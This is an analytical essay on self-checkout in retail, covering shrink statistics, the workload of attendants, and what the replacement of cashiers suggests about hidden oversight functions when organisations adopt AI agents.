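# What the Self-Checkout Retreat Teaches About Replacing Human Oversight with AI Agents

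## What changed when customers began to scan their own shopping?

A self-checkout is a till where customers scan and pay for their own goods. Supermarkets use it most, but home-improvement stores, convenience shops and some clothing chains have it too. The machines usually stand in a group, and an employee called the attendant watches over them and helps customers. Some shops also let customers scan goods as they shop, using a handheld scanner the shop lends them or their own phones. The fixed machine is the most common kind, according to *Self Checkout*, a guide from ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that studies how shops lose stock. The word "self-checkout" on its own refers to this kind.

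### The same basket at two tills

A customer at a staffed till might unload a bag of loose grapes, four tins of cat food in different flavours and a bottle of wine with a security tag. The cashier scans the barcode on each tin, and the till looks up the price. The grapes have no barcode, so the cashier recognises them, weighs them and keys in a code. Before selling the wine, the cashier looks at the customer, asks for identification if unsure of their age, and takes off the tag.

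A trained cashier also checks for items the customer has not unloaded. For *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in the United States. One, who ran a small shop on a military base, recited two acronyms for this check, BOB ("bottom of the basket") and LISA ("look inside for all items"). The customer then pays, the cashier sees the payment go through, and the customer leaves.

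At self-checkout, the customer handles the goods. They find a free machine, scan each tin and put it in the bagging area, which is a scale. They pick the grapes by name from a menu on the screen. The wine stops the sale until the attendant comes over. The customer then pays at the machine and leaves.

| Step | Who does it at a staffed till | Who does it at self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Find the barcode and scan the item | Cashier | Customer |
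| Look up the price | Machine | Machine |
| Identify loose produce | Cashier | Customer, from a menu |
| Notice goods left in the trolley | Cashier | Attendant, if free to look; cameras in some shops |
| Match what goes into the bag with what went over the scanner | Cashier, in the same movement | Machine, by weight; the attendant clears the alerts |
| Check the customer's age | Cashier | Attendant, after the machine stops the sale |
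| Remove the security tag | Cashier | Usually the attendant |
| Cancel a wrong scan | Cashier | Attendant |
| Take the payment | Cashier | Machine |
| See that the payment has cleared before the customer goes | Cashier | Attendant, from a distance |

Scanning shopping correctly is harder than it looks. A customer who has forgotten what kind of apple is in the bag may pick the cheapest on the menu. *Self-Checkout Loss* (Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020), a design study partly funded by the machine maker NCR, reports one shopper who admitted doing this. A customer in a hurry, buying chicken and beef cat food at the same price, may scan one chicken tin four times. The shop gets the right money, but its records show four chicken and no beef, so it reorders the wrong mix. ECR Retail Loss lists several errors of this sort, including scanning only one item of a buy-one-get-one-free pair because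 the second is free. It also lists scanning the same item twice, which costs the customer money.

### How the machine checks the customer

The weight check is the main substitute for a cashier handling each item. A self-checkout patent on file at the Canadian Intellectual Property Office describes a machine with a packing scale beside the scanner, which compares each change in weight with the stored data for the product. A 450-gram tin should add 450 grams. If the weight rises without a matching scan, the machine halts the sale and announces an unexpected item in the bagging area.

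The weight check depends on an accurate list of weights. ECR Retail Loss warns that false alarms multiply when a shop lets the list go out of date. A grocery cashier in rural Pennsylvania told Moradi and colleagues that a customer can disrupt the whole transaction just by moving something around. The scale registers nothing when an item stays in the trolley or goes straight into a bag beside the machine, and some shops set it to tolerate an unscanned item or two. The check also can't detect when a customer declares grapes to be onions, because the weight still matches.

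When a customer scans age-restricted goods, the machine locks the sale and alerts an attendant, who looks at the customer and approves or refuses the sale. *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (ECR Retail Loss, 2022) reports a survey of more than 6,000 attendants at nine large retailers. In the survey, 62% said that age checks came up many times an hour, 59% said the same of security tags, and 56% said the same of weight alerts. The nine companies volunteered, so they may not be typical, and the attendants were estimating from memory.

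Other alerts go to the customer first. In some shops, overhead cameras follow each item across the scanner, and if the till doesn't record it, the screen prompts the customer to scan again. Lights above the machines are meant to show customers and attendants the status of each one, with mixed success. When Gamman and colleagues shadowed attendants at four retailers, staff told them that customers thought a red light meant the till was closed, and one attendant found the lights distracting and preferred to watch the shoppers. Attendants had to read the list on the customer's screen to confirm that an avocado had been entered as an avocado, and the list is difficult to read from a few machines away.

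Payment has a similar weakness. The same researchers found that neither the shopper nor the attendant could easily tell when a contactless payment had worked. Someone buying a sandwich may tap a card, decline a receipt and leave without noticing that the payment failed. This is a walkaway, in which a customer leaves self-checkout without paying for any of their goods. In a missed scan, an item goes unscanned, deliberately or by mistake, while the customer pays for the rest. Convenience Store (2026) notes that most technology for detecting missed scans is poorly suited to walkaways.

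### Four decades of self-checkout

DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts* recounts that David R. Humble, the president of an American electronics firm, built a prototype in the early 1980s after standing in a long queue at a Florida grocery shop, and that the first machines went into a Kroger supermarket in Atlanta in 1986. Those early systems left more to staff than today's do. At a Kroger in Morrow, Georgia, in 1989, customers scanned their goods and a sensor on the conveyor belt checked that they had scanned everything, but they still paid a cashier. Los Angeles Times' *Ringing It Up* reported that Kroger had no plans to extend the idea to its other 1,234 stores, but by 2005 the chain offered self-checkout in more than 1,600, according to Progressive Grocer's *Kroger Finalized Big Self-checkout Program*. The share of American supermarkets with the machines rose from 6% in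 1999 to 38% in 2003. Self-checkout surged again during the Covid-19 pandemic, which Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* attributes to public-health concerns; shops were also short of workers. From 2023 several chains, including Target and the British grocer Booths, began to cut back.

Self-checkout remained common after the cutbacks. The University of Leicester (2026) reported that it accounted for 54% of transactions in a study of 39 retailers commissioned by ECR Retail Loss. That figure covers only shops that offer self-checkout, at retailers that shared data. The Grocer lists retailers from countries as different as Germany, Turkey and the United States. Customers take smaller baskets to the machines, so self-checkout transactions bring in 41% of sales, according to Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*.

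For American grocery shops, the trade association FMI (2026) gives a lower share, about a third, with some 60% of transactions still at cashier lanes. But Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-checkout a Failed Experiment?* cites a study that put grocery self-checkout at 55% in 2022. The figures depend on which shops are counted, so relying heavily on any one of them would be a mistake.

### Work that went to the customer

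Self-checkout doesn't automate most of the cashier's job. The customer picks up the tin, finds the barcode and turns it to the scanner. Moradi and colleagues call this "pseudo-automation", in which a technology passes a task from a paid employee to an unpaid, untrained customer and leaves the task itself largely as it was. The manager of the shop on the military base asked for a replacement when one of three employees retired, and head office sent a self-checkout machine instead.

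Shops had moved work to customers before. Until the early twentieth century, a grocery clerk fetched the goods on a customer's list. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly, where customers took goods off the shelves themselves. According to CNN, Piggly Wiggly promised lower prices in return for the extra effort, while the main purpose of self-checkout was to reduce shops' labour costs. A newspaper reported in 1988 that it could cut spending on cashiers by as much as 66%. Customers did get a shorter wait when the machines worked. The argument over whether that was a fair exchange is nearly as old as the machines. At a trade show in 1990, a spokesman for the food workers' union told Schoenburg (1990) that few customers would think it a convenience to "do the work for the store". The finance chief of CheckRobot, Humble's company, answered that most customers liked it and that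 it was faster at quiet times, when shops closed most of their staffed lanes.

Fairness aside, moving the scanning from cashiers to customers matters because shops train cashiers, pay them and can discipline them. Customers have had no training and may gain from a mistake, and the shop can do little about it short of accusing them of theft. A Californian cashier told Moradi and colleagues that being paid made the difference, because people on the clock feel a need to get it right. ECR Retail Loss, which does not oppose self-checkout itself, calls the transfer "a radical leap of faith" in customers' accuracy and honesty. Shops therefore have to watch customers much more closely than they had to watch cashiers.

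The term does not fit every row of the table, because the machine does take the payment and compare the weights. Some newer systems also remove the scanning. The clothing chain Uniqlo identifies goods by radio tags, and Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops use cameras and sensors to charge customers for what they carry out. Even in Amazon's shops, the human work may only have moved out of sight. The Information, a technology news site, reported that around 1,000 people in India had reviewed roughly 70% of the system's transactions in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said that the workers were doing ordinary data labelling for its AI.

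### Losses, oversight and AI agents

Shrink is the stock a retailer loses through theft, error or damage, usually measured as a percentage of sales. Small changes matter, so retailers count them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. For a chain with annual sales of €100 million, one basis point is €10,000, and a shrink rate of 1.5%, or 150 basis points, is €1.5 million. Self-checkout tends to raise shrink, though by how much is disputed. Wage savings appear in the next payroll, but a missed scan often goes unnoticed until the next stock count, when staff find less stock than the records show and can't tell why.

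The cashier's handling of such losses was an oversight function, which is anything a person does that prevents, detects or corrects an error or abuse in a process. Some oversight functions are obvious. Every shop knew that someone had to check the age of a customer buying wine, so the machine stops and waits for an employee. A hidden oversight function is one that appears in no job description, procedure or performance measure, so a plan to replace the employee can easily leave it out.

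Offices now face a version of the same decision with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. In an accounts department, an agent might open a supplier's emailed invoice, match it to the purchase order, enter the amount in the ledger and schedule the payment. If the amounts disagree, it passes the invoice to a clerk. This kind of hand-over, like the one for a bottle of wine at self-checkout, is called an escalation. But the clerk who used to process every invoice may also have noticed that a familiar supplier's bank details had changed, even if nobody had asked for that check.

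The comparison is limited because self-checkout gave the work to customers, who can profit from an unscanned item, whereas an AI agent does the work itself and has nothing to gain personally. Which oversight functions did shops overlook when they replaced cashiers, and do organisations lose similar ones when they replace staff with AI agents? If so, how can they identify those functions before the staff who perform them leave?

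## How much more do shops lose at self-checkout?

ECR Retail Loss's 2026 study of 39 retailers, which put self-checkout at 54% of transactions, is the largest study of losses at the machines. Its author, Matt Hopkins, is a criminologist at the University of Leicester, and the retailers that gave him data have combined sales of about €1 trillion a year. Store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after retailers introduced self-checkout, according to the university. Shops with the machines also lost 33% more than shops without them, The Grocer reported. The Grocer called the 22% a rise in theft, but the figure covers all store losses, including goods that customers forgot to scan.

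Shrink is a small share of sales, so a 22% rise is less money than it may sound. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells cameras for spotting missed scans, puts the rise at 0.26 percentage points of sales across eight grocers and 1,300 shops. Together, the two figures imply shrink rose from about 1.2% of sales to a little over 1.4%. A supermarket with €20 million in annual sales would lose an extra €52,000 a year.

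The 33% gap is weaker evidence than the first-year rise because it compares different shops. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) describes the shops without self-checkout as comparable, but retailers may well have installed the machines first in their busiest city branches, where theft may already have been higher. The British figures offer some support for this. Everseen gives average shrink of 1.96% in British shops with self-checkout and 1.35% in those without. It calls this a 31% difference, but measured from the lower figure it is 45%. The gap of 0.61 percentage points is more than twice the first-year rise, so either the shops differed from the start or losses kept growing after the first year.

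A before-and-after comparison avoids that problem, since each shop keeps its location and most of its customers. But if shoplifting was rising everywhere at the time, part of the 22% would have happened without the machines. In Britain, shoplifting rose 25% in 2023–24 and another 13% the following year, according to Briggs (2025).

Total store losses also include goods that never reach a till. Briggs describes how Trigo, a company that sells camera systems for shops, reviewed more than 1,000 verified theft cases and found that only 20% of the stolen items reached the self-checkout. Thieves had hidden many of the others. Hiding a bottle under a coat isn't a failure of self-checkout, though it may get easier when a shop has fewer employees near the door. A rise in total shrink doesn't show how much is due to that effect and how much to missed scans.

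The 39 retailers also chose to take part. It is hard to guess which way this skews the average, because a company with a serious problem and one proud of its controls both have a reason to join. Retail Customer Experience notes that the effect varied widely with the retailer, the type of shop and its customers. Self-checkout does seem to increase losses, but the increase at an individual chain may differ from 22%.

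### Many small losses and a few large ones

Missed scans are the most common loss. They happen in 1% to 4.8% of self-checkout transactions and cost the shop €2.50 each on average, according to the University of Leicester. Customers pick the wrong product from the menu in 0.18% to 0.2% of transactions, which costs €1.50 each time. Walkaways, where customers leave without paying, are much rarer but cost €88 on average, about as much as 35 missed scans.

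The €2.50 figure has some independent support. In an earlier study, staff at a British grocer found 486,000 items in a year that customers using handheld scanners had not scanned. The items were worth just over €1.2 million, or about €2.50 each.

It is much harder to say how often walkaways happen. Everseen gives 90 for every 10,000 additional self-checkout transactions, or 900 per 100,000, losing shops €79,200. That rate can't be right if the other figures are, because Everseen also puts total losses at about 0.46% of self-checkout sales. For 900 walkaways to fit within that total, the average customer would have to spend around €180 or more at the machine, twice the value of the average walkaway. The 90 may include customers who gave up and left their shopping behind, which takes up staff time but loses little stock.

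The walkaway rate can also be estimated from a survey of 18 retailers in ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem* (2025). Some of the retailers estimated that walkaways made up 20% to 30% of self-checkout losses. If missed scans and wrong products account for the rest, there would be roughly 8 to 60 walkaways per 100,000 transactions. The table uses that estimate and assumes one missed scan in each affected transaction.

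| Loss per 100,000 self-checkout transactions | Incidents | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scans | 1,000 to 4,800 | €2.50 | €2,500 to €12,000 |
| Wrong product selected | 180 to 200 | €1.50 | €270 to €300 |
| Walkaways (estimated) | 8 to 60 | €88 | €700 to €5,300 |
| All three | | | €3,500 to €17,600 |

The walkaway row is the least certain. Several of the 18 retailers admitted they had no reliable data, and others put walkaways at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. The top of that range is higher than Everseen's figure for total self-checkout losses. Almost all the retailers agreed the problem was getting worse as more customers used self-checkout and paid by contactless card.

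Small changes in the walkaway rate have a large effect on a shop's losses. At the low end of the range for missed scans, 28 walkaways per 100,000 transactions would cost a shop as much as all its missed scans. At the high end, it would take 136, or about one in 700. A shop that counts incidents will notice the missed scans but may overlook walkaways that cost it a similar amount.

### One basis point for every 1% of sales

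Before 2026, the usual way to estimate the cost was a rule from Adrian Beck, also a criminologist at Leicester. In ECR Retail Loss's *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), he advised shops to expect one basis point of extra shrink for every 1% of sales that went through fixed self-checkout. If half of the supermarket's €20 million in annual sales goes through the machines, the rule gives an extra loss of 50 basis points, or 0.5% of all sales, which is €100,000 a year. That is 1% of the €10 million that customers scan themselves.

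Beck called this a 75% increase in shrink because he compared it with an average grocery shrink of 0.67% of sales. For a shop already losing 1.2%, the same €100,000 is an increase of about 42%. This makes percentage increases from different studies hard to compare, so euros or basis points are safer.

The rule drew on 13 large retailers, including Tesco, Walmart and Kroger, and on several kinds of evidence. At three grocers, losses were 33% to 147% higher in shops with self-checkout than in shops without it. At a fourth retailer, which didn't mainly sell groceries, the gap was only 8%. It had at most four machines in each shop and an attendant watching them closely. Beck could not check whether any of the four retailers had compared similar shops.

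He also looked at whether losses rose with use. In data from just over 2,000 shops, those that put 40-odd per cent of transactions through self-checkout lost 5 to 7 basis points more than those in the low 30s. Above 50 per cent, the difference was 13 to 21 basis points. That is roughly half to one basis point for each extra 1 per cent of transactions, which loosely fits the rule. Another retailer's shops with seven to ten machines lost 53 basis points more than those with none, but shops with that many machines are presumably also bigger and busier.

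The most direct measurement came from video. One retailer used software that compared camera footage with the till's records, and another had trained observers watch every self-checkout transaction in 20 shops for a week. The two retailers had €72 billion of self-checkout sales between them. Unscanned goods were worth 0.44% of those sales, which would be €44,000 a year in the example shop.

Beck raised the figure from 0.44 to 1 partly because the videos left out walkaways and wrong products. He also drew on interviews and his "own reflections and experience". More than half of the best-known number in the field is therefore his allowance for things nobody had measured. The allowance was reasonable, but both retailers had switched off their weight checks, which may already have pushed the 0.44 above the figure for a shop with working scales.

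Later figures suggest the rule overestimates losses at a typical shop. For the example shop, Everseen's figure of 0.46% of self-checkout sales comes to €46,000 a year, and the first-year rise of 0.26 points comes to €52,000. About €50,000 now looks like a better estimate than €100,000.

One figure circulated from the 2026 study points the other way, but it doesn't fit the first-year rise in losses reported in the same study. Everseen states that losses rise by 0.030% to 0.048% for every additional 1% of transactions moved to self-checkout. Dremin, who writes a business newsletter, compared this with Beck's 0.01% and concluded that self-checkout had become much riskier. At Everseen's rate, a shop with 54% of its transactions at self-checkout would lose an extra 1.6% to 2.6% of its sales, which is six to ten times the first-year rise. A tenth of Everseen's figure would fit well, so somebody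 may have misplaced a decimal point.

None of these estimates shows whether self-checkout loses a shop money overall, because they leave out the wages it saves and the sales the shop misses when its stock records are wrong and a product runs out. Beck pointed out that they also leave out the losses cashiers cause. Some cashiers practise "sweethearting", where they skip scanning items for friends and family, and a shop with fewer cashiers should have less of it. Beck had no data to estimate that saving.

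NCR, which makes self-checkout machines, helped pay for the 2018 study and, according to Fuels Market News, launched the results jointly with the ECR group. A machine maker would presumably prefer a low estimate of losses, so the funding probably doesn't explain Beck's high one. Companies that sell alternatives or security systems benefit from high estimates, and their figures tend to be higher.

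The best-known of these is from Grabango, a checkout-technology company. CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales* reported Grabango's finding that shops lose 3.5% of sales with self-checkout, more than 16 times as much as with cashiers. That is over seven times the 0.46% from Everseen, also a vendor. At Grabango's rate, the example shop would lose €350,000 a year on its self-checkout sales alone. A chain would find it hard to overlook losses that large, and the ECR studies of fixed machines found nothing close to them.

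Another high figure comes from a study of mobile scanning, not fixed self-checkout machines. Beck and Hopkins examined nearly 12 million shopping trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015. ASIS International, reporting on the study, said that self-checkout had raised losses by 122%, to 3.9% of turnover. Fortune (2024) correctly gave the rate as 3.97% for mobile scanning, but in a passage about self-checkout kiosks, where a reader could easily take it for a kiosk figure.

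Estimates of losses when customers scan items as they shop vary widely. Beck's 2018 study estimated net losses from handheld scanners at 0.31% of sales when staff rechecked a few items in each basket, and at 4.68% when one grocer's staff rechecked everything.

### Why an earlier study found almost no loss

Seven years before the one-basis-point rule, Beck (2011) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss*, arguing that the available data showed little effect on shrink. Manufacturers had told retailers the same. IBM, which sold the machines, stated that shrink was often the same or lower in self-checkout lanes, but didn't explain how it knew. Many articles cited a 1995 NCR report that supposedly showed a fall in shrink, but Beck couldn't find it.

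He acknowledged in ECR Retail Loss' *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout* (2011) that his own evidence was thin. He asked four British retailers for shrink figures from 40 shops before and after they introduced self-checkout, and for a comparison group of similar shops. None could supply exactly what he wanted. One had introduced home delivery in the same shops at the same time, so nobody could separate the two effects.

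Only one retailer had data that Beck considered reliable. Over 12 months, it compared shrink in 66 high-risk shops with self-checkout to shrink in 38 without it, and found a difference of 3 basis points, too small to distinguish from chance. It also compared shrink in 27 shops for 12 weeks before and after installation and found no significant change, but 12 weeks gives customers little time to learn what they can get away with. A second retailer's shrink rose by 20 basis points, but in just five shops.

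An American chain used cameras to look for missed scans. At its staffed tills, nearly 30,000 of 425 million items (0.007%) went unscanned, compared with 554 of 23 million (0.002%) at self-checkout. Cashiers therefore appeared to be about three times as likely as customers to miss an item.

That comparison looks doubtful now. If customers bought ten items each, the cameras caught a missed scan in about one self-checkout transaction in 4,000. In the 2026 study, the rate was at least one in 100. The system probably missed most of what went wrong at self-checkout. Customers may also have become more careless or less honest, but that is unlikely to explain a forty-fold difference. Beck noted in 2018 that retailers had first used this kind of technology to watch cashiers, and that it rarely caught items left in the trolley. The system also did not count wrong products or customers who left without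 paying.

The American chain also relied on self-checkout far less than the retailers in the 2018 and 2026 studies, with only 5% of its items going through the machines. By Beck's later rule, a shop with that share of its sales at self-checkout would lose an extra 5 basis points, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between shops.

By 2018, several retailers had turned off the weight check because it annoyed customers. At one grocer, losses were 52% higher in shops with weight-checking machines than in shops with no self-checkout, and 147% higher in shops whose machines had no weight check. The last group had only 32 shops, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference suggests that part of the change between 2011 and 2018 was real and not just a result of better measurement.

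Beck found in 2018 that many retailers still weren't measuring these losses. Several companies, including multinationals with many thousands of machines, agreed to take part in his study and then withdrew when they discovered they had no useful data. An employee at one retailer told him that everyone knew self-checkout had a cost, but that it was "one of those numbers that the Operations Team could dismiss or refute".

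Retailers had also employed cashiers for a century without finding out how much they lost at staffed tills, or how much more they would have lost without cashiers. In 2011 Beck called for research into losses at staffed tills, since without that baseline no one could tell how much self-checkout added.

### Have losses risen since 2018?

Press reports of the 2026 study seem to disagree because they used different measures. The Grocer reported that self-checkout losses had increased since 2018 as a percentage of all store sales, while Convenience Store reported that total losses from every cause were no higher. Dremin's newsletter gives figures that show how the two reports are consistent.

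| Measure | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for every €100 that customers spend at self-checkout | €0.44 | €0.46 |
| Self-checkout loss for every €100 of total store sales | €0.12 | €0.28 |
| Self-checkout's share of all store losses | Under 10% | 28.5% |

A sale at self-checkout was about as risky in 2024 as in 2018, but far more sales went through the machines, so self-checkout losses more than doubled as a share of the shop's total sales. Total losses did not rise. Beck put self-checkout's share of store losses at 9.5% in 2018, which together with the €0.12 implies total losses of about €1.26 for every €100 of sales. The 2024 figures imply about €0.98.

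These numbers are second-hand and aren't fully consistent. If self-checkout takes 41% of sales, as Neerman reported, then losing €0.46 per €100 at the machines comes to €0.19 per €100 across the shop, not €0.28. The figures may come from different groups of retailers. The explanation still holds, though, because even €0.19 would be a clear increase on 2018.

The loss on each €100 spent at the machines hardly changed, though it should have fallen if retailers had become much better at managing self-checkout. Convenience Store may therefore have been too generous in taking the steady total as a sign that the industry was learning to do so. But customers were growing used to the machines and British shoplifting was rising sharply, so retailers' efforts may have prevented larger losses. The fall in total losses could have come from better control in other parts of the shop, or from a different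 set of retailers.

### Theft or honest mistakes?

Retailers in the 2026 study estimated that theft made up anywhere from 6% to 80% of the loss. The range is so wide that most of them must have been guessing.

Theft is hard to tell from error, because a thief and a distracted parent can make the same movement. The video observers in the 2018 study could see that an item had gone unscanned, but Beck concluded that nobody could say why with any confidence. Asking the customer doesn't help much, because a thief can claim to have thought the item had scanned or the card had gone through. Retailers told Beck in 2011 that they had secured very few convictions.

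Colin Peacock, who coordinates ECR Retail Loss' work with retailers, told The Grocer that "ordinary people making everyday mistakes" cause most of the loss. Customers correct themselves more than 80% of the time when the screen asks them to check an item, which fits his view. But a thief who sees the prompt also has a reason to scan the item, so the corrections are only weak evidence that the missed scans were mistakes.

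Mistakes that cost the customer money are better evidence of how common honest errors are, since customers have no reason to overcharge themselves on purpose. At three retailers in the 2018 study, 23% of the errors that staff found with handheld scanners were items that customers had scanned too many times. The other 77% were items they hadn't scanned at all. If honest customers miss an item about as often as they scan one twice, honest mistakes would account for 46% of the errors, and the other 54% could be theft. But forgetting an item is probably easier than scanning it twice, and staff who recheck only part of a basket rarely notice a double scan. Both would make the honest share larger.

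It is hard to tell from the products whether customers were stealing or making mistakes. The items that customers most often failed to scan at the British grocer were reusable carrier bags, followed by loose bananas and semi-skimmed milk, which don't suggest widespread theft. By value, a 20-pack of Budweiser topped the list. That looks more like theft, but the pack carried several barcodes, and the retailer suspected that customers were scanning the wrong one.

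Surveys of shoppers have a similar weakness. In a 2025 survey by The Grocer, almost 40% of British shoppers said they had failed to scan at least one item, and 38% said they had put through the wrong loose product. These figures suggest that such errors are widespread, but not how many were deliberate or how often the same person made them.

Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. If 95 out of 100 incidents were honest missed scans at €2.50 each and five were deliberate walkaways at €88 each, theft would make up 5% of the incidents but 65% of the losses. Two retailers with these same records could disagree, one blaming its scanners and the other blaming criminals. Peacock could be right that most incidents are mistakes even if theft causes most of the losses.

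Hopkins advises shops to spend less effort guessing customers' intentions and more making it easy for them to scan correctly. That makes sense for an unscanned bag of bananas, because the shop loses the same amount whatever the customer was thinking. It is less helpful to an attendant who sees someone heading for the door with €88 of unpaid shopping and has a few seconds to decide whether to offer help or call security.

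## What happened to the staff who remained?

A cashier serves one customer at a time, but an attendant may have nine or more people at the machines at once, and has to help the ones who are stuck while watching the rest. In his 2022 survey for ECR Retail Loss, Adrian Beck asked attendants how well they managed this. Of the 6,170 who replied, 59% usually worked alone, and 38% of those lone attendants watched seven or more machines.

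Only 37% of attendants said they could monitor all their machines. Another 38% said they could do so only when it was quiet, and 25% said they could not do so at all. Even among attendants with one to four machines, only 47% said they could monitor them all, and the share fell to 26% among those with nine or more.

Beck also asked how many machines one person could manage, and 84% of attendants said six or fewer. But at a 2021 ECR Retail Loss meeting on measuring self-checkout, many retailers reported targets of six to twelve machines per attendant, though only one was testing twelve.

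Retailers passed Beck's survey to their own staff, and one company supplied 3,072 of the replies, almost exactly half. Everseen, the camera company, paid part of the cost. Attendants also had an obvious interest in saying they were overstretched. About 96% thought extra staff would be an effective remedy for problems at self-checkout, and Beck wrote of their wish for more help, "who wouldn't?!" That interest doesn't explain why attendants with many machines coped less well than those with few, since both groups would like more colleagues. But shops with nine machines are probably busier than shops with four, so crowds may explain some of the difference.

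### Why one more machine can be too many

A calculation with made-up numbers helps explain how an attendant's job can go from manageable to impossible. Suppose one attendant watches six machines. Each machine raises four alerts an hour at random moments, and each alert takes two minutes on average to clear. That makes 24 alerts and 48 minutes of work an hour, so the attendant is busy 80% of the time.

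If an alert came exactly every two and a half minutes and always took two minutes, no customer would ever wait. Random alerts come in clusters, though, and the attendant can't use a quiet spell to clear alerts that haven't happened yet. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and one person serving, known as M/M/1, the average wait is the time one job takes, multiplied by the share of time the server is busy and divided by the share they are free:

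2 minutes × 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 8 minutes

A seventh machine adds only eight minutes of work an hour, but it keeps the attendant busy 93% of the time and raises the average wait to 28 minutes. With an eighth machine, alerts arrive faster than one person can clear them.

| Machines | Alerts an hour | Attendant's time spent on alerts | Minutes an hour left for watching | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
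| 4 | 16 | 53% | 28 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 67% | 20 | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 24 | 80% | 12 | 8 minutes |
| 7 | 28 | 93% | 4 | 28 minutes |
| 8 | 32 | More than 100% | None | Keeps growing |

With up to seven machines, the attendant still clears every alert, but all the extra work takes time away from looking around. Attendants cut back on watching first because each alert comes with a stopped machine and an impatient customer, whereas nobody calls them over when a customer slips an unscanned steak into a bag. A shop could therefore lose most of its unprompted watching while its records still showed that attendants had answered every alert. The same arithmetic applies to a person supervising several AI agents that stop at random to ask for approval.

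The longest waits in the table are exaggerated. An average wait of 28 minutes would mean about 14 stopped machines at any moment, and this shop has seven. A stopped machine raises no new alerts, which keeps the queue of alerts short. O'Reilly's *12.6 Finite Population Model (M / M / 1 with Finite Source)*, a section of a management textbook, treats small groups of machines as a separate case for this reason. With the same inputs, that model gives an average wait of only 1.8 minutes at six machines and 2.4 at seven. Some of the waiting shifts to the queue for a working machine, because stopped machines can't serve the next customers.

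In the corrected model, the attendant still has less time to watch each machine as machines are added. Going from four machines to eight cuts the attendant's free time from 33 minutes an hour to 12, so the time available to watch each machine falls from about eight minutes an hour to one and a half.

The number of alerts matters as much as the number of machines. At the 2021 meeting, one retailer reported that staff had to step in on 3% of transactions, while others put it at 30% or more. Shops that sell spirits, for example, need more age checks. If each machine serves 20 customers an hour and an alert still takes two minutes, twelve machines at the 3% rate would need about 14 minutes of the attendant's hour. At 30%, five machines would take up the whole hour. This may be why so many attendants with four machines or fewer struggled. However, two minutes is probably too long for a simple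 age check. If every alert took one minute, an attendant could watch twelve machines with the same 80% load as in the six-machine example.

### Turning to one customer means turning away from the others

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 cashiers, all of whom had worked at both self-checkout and staffed tills. One, at a big-box store, described running between machines to check identification and take off discounts while managers wanted the line to keep moving. "I can only be with one customer at a time," he said. A former cashier thought that customers at a staffed till know somebody is watching, but that they find it easier to decide not to scan the dog food when one attendant has six or seven people to watch.

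A cashier at a large grocery chain said that thieves take advantage of this by working in pairs, with one setting off an alert to draw the attendant over while the other is at a different machine. This is one employee's account, and it doesn't show how common the trick is. But it makes sense that it would work, since anyone who can set off an alert can control where the attendant goes.

Shops expect attendants to do more than clear alerts. ECR Retail Loss recommends that they stand somewhere central and visible, make eye contact, talk to customers and know what to look for. They can do little of that while dealing with a frozen screen. One attendant in Beck's survey worried that other customers might be bagging goods "as soon as I turn my back". Beck concluded that most attendants, at least at busy times, could manage only a "highly reactive, alert driven, light touch approach".

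When Beck asked attendants to rank their duties, 55% put helping the shopper first, 27% responding to alerts, and 18% preventing abuse of the system. He took this as good news, and helping a customer does bring the attendant close enough to notice an unscanned item. The ranking also suggests that an attendant who has to choose will usually go to the customer asking for help.

At some retailers, the same attendant may also have to recheck part of the shopping of customers who scan with handheld devices. Some retailers recheck 60% of the items or more. Beck warned that attendants would be tempted to cut these checks short when customers at the fixed machines were waiting.

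Self-checkout is sometimes quiet. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania found it boring most of the time because few customers wanted to use the machines, and he sometimes tidied nearby displays. An attendant at a dollar store played games on his phone when the manager wasn't around. So the free minutes in the table are the most time attendants could spend watching, and some will spend them on something else. Other cashiers liked the changes of pace. One who had worked at a home-improvement store found self-checkout more interesting than working a till, because after a rush there was time to clean up and check the receipt rolls.

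### Work that starts with a problem

A self-checkout attendant usually meets customers only after something has gone wrong, whereas a cashier at a staffed till handles mostly routine transactions and can greet customers before there is a problem. The grocery cashier who described thieves working in pairs gave two examples from the day of her interview. In the first, a customer called her over after ringing up organic lemons instead of ordinary ones. While helping, she saw two unpaid items in the customer's bag and asked whether the customer wanted to pay for them. The customer swore at her. In the second, she asked two women about some meat they had left at the bottom of their trolley, and they demanded to know why she was watching them.

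In both cases she had done what a cashier would have done. But a cashier checks the bottom of the trolley as part of ringing up the order, so customers have little reason to take it personally. At self-checkout, the customer has already had a chance to scan the meat, so the same question can sound like an accusation.

In Beck's survey, 32% of attendants who answered the question said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly, and only 11% said it never happened. Attendants with more machines reported it more often, but the correlation was weak (0.19, where 1 is perfect). Beck's suggestion that longer waits made customers angrier is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because busy shops have more machines and more customers who might lose their temper.

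Attendants have found ways to avoid conflict with customers. One is to blame the machine, which Moradi and colleagues call "scapegoating". At a health-food shop, staff who notice someone leaving without paying run after them and say the card didn't go through. Staff often don't know whether the customer meant to steal, but this explanation avoids insulting an honest customer and lets a thief come back and pay without admitting anything.

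Staff also use offers of help as a way to watch customers. Moradi and colleagues call this "hyperservicing", and a worker at a home-improvement shop called it "customer servicing them to death". He and his coworkers would ask a customer with a trolley full of tools what they were building. Several customers then abandoned trolleys of expensive goods near the exit, and staff assumed they had planned to leave without paying. The method takes time and judgement because workers must decide whom to approach without an alert to guide them.

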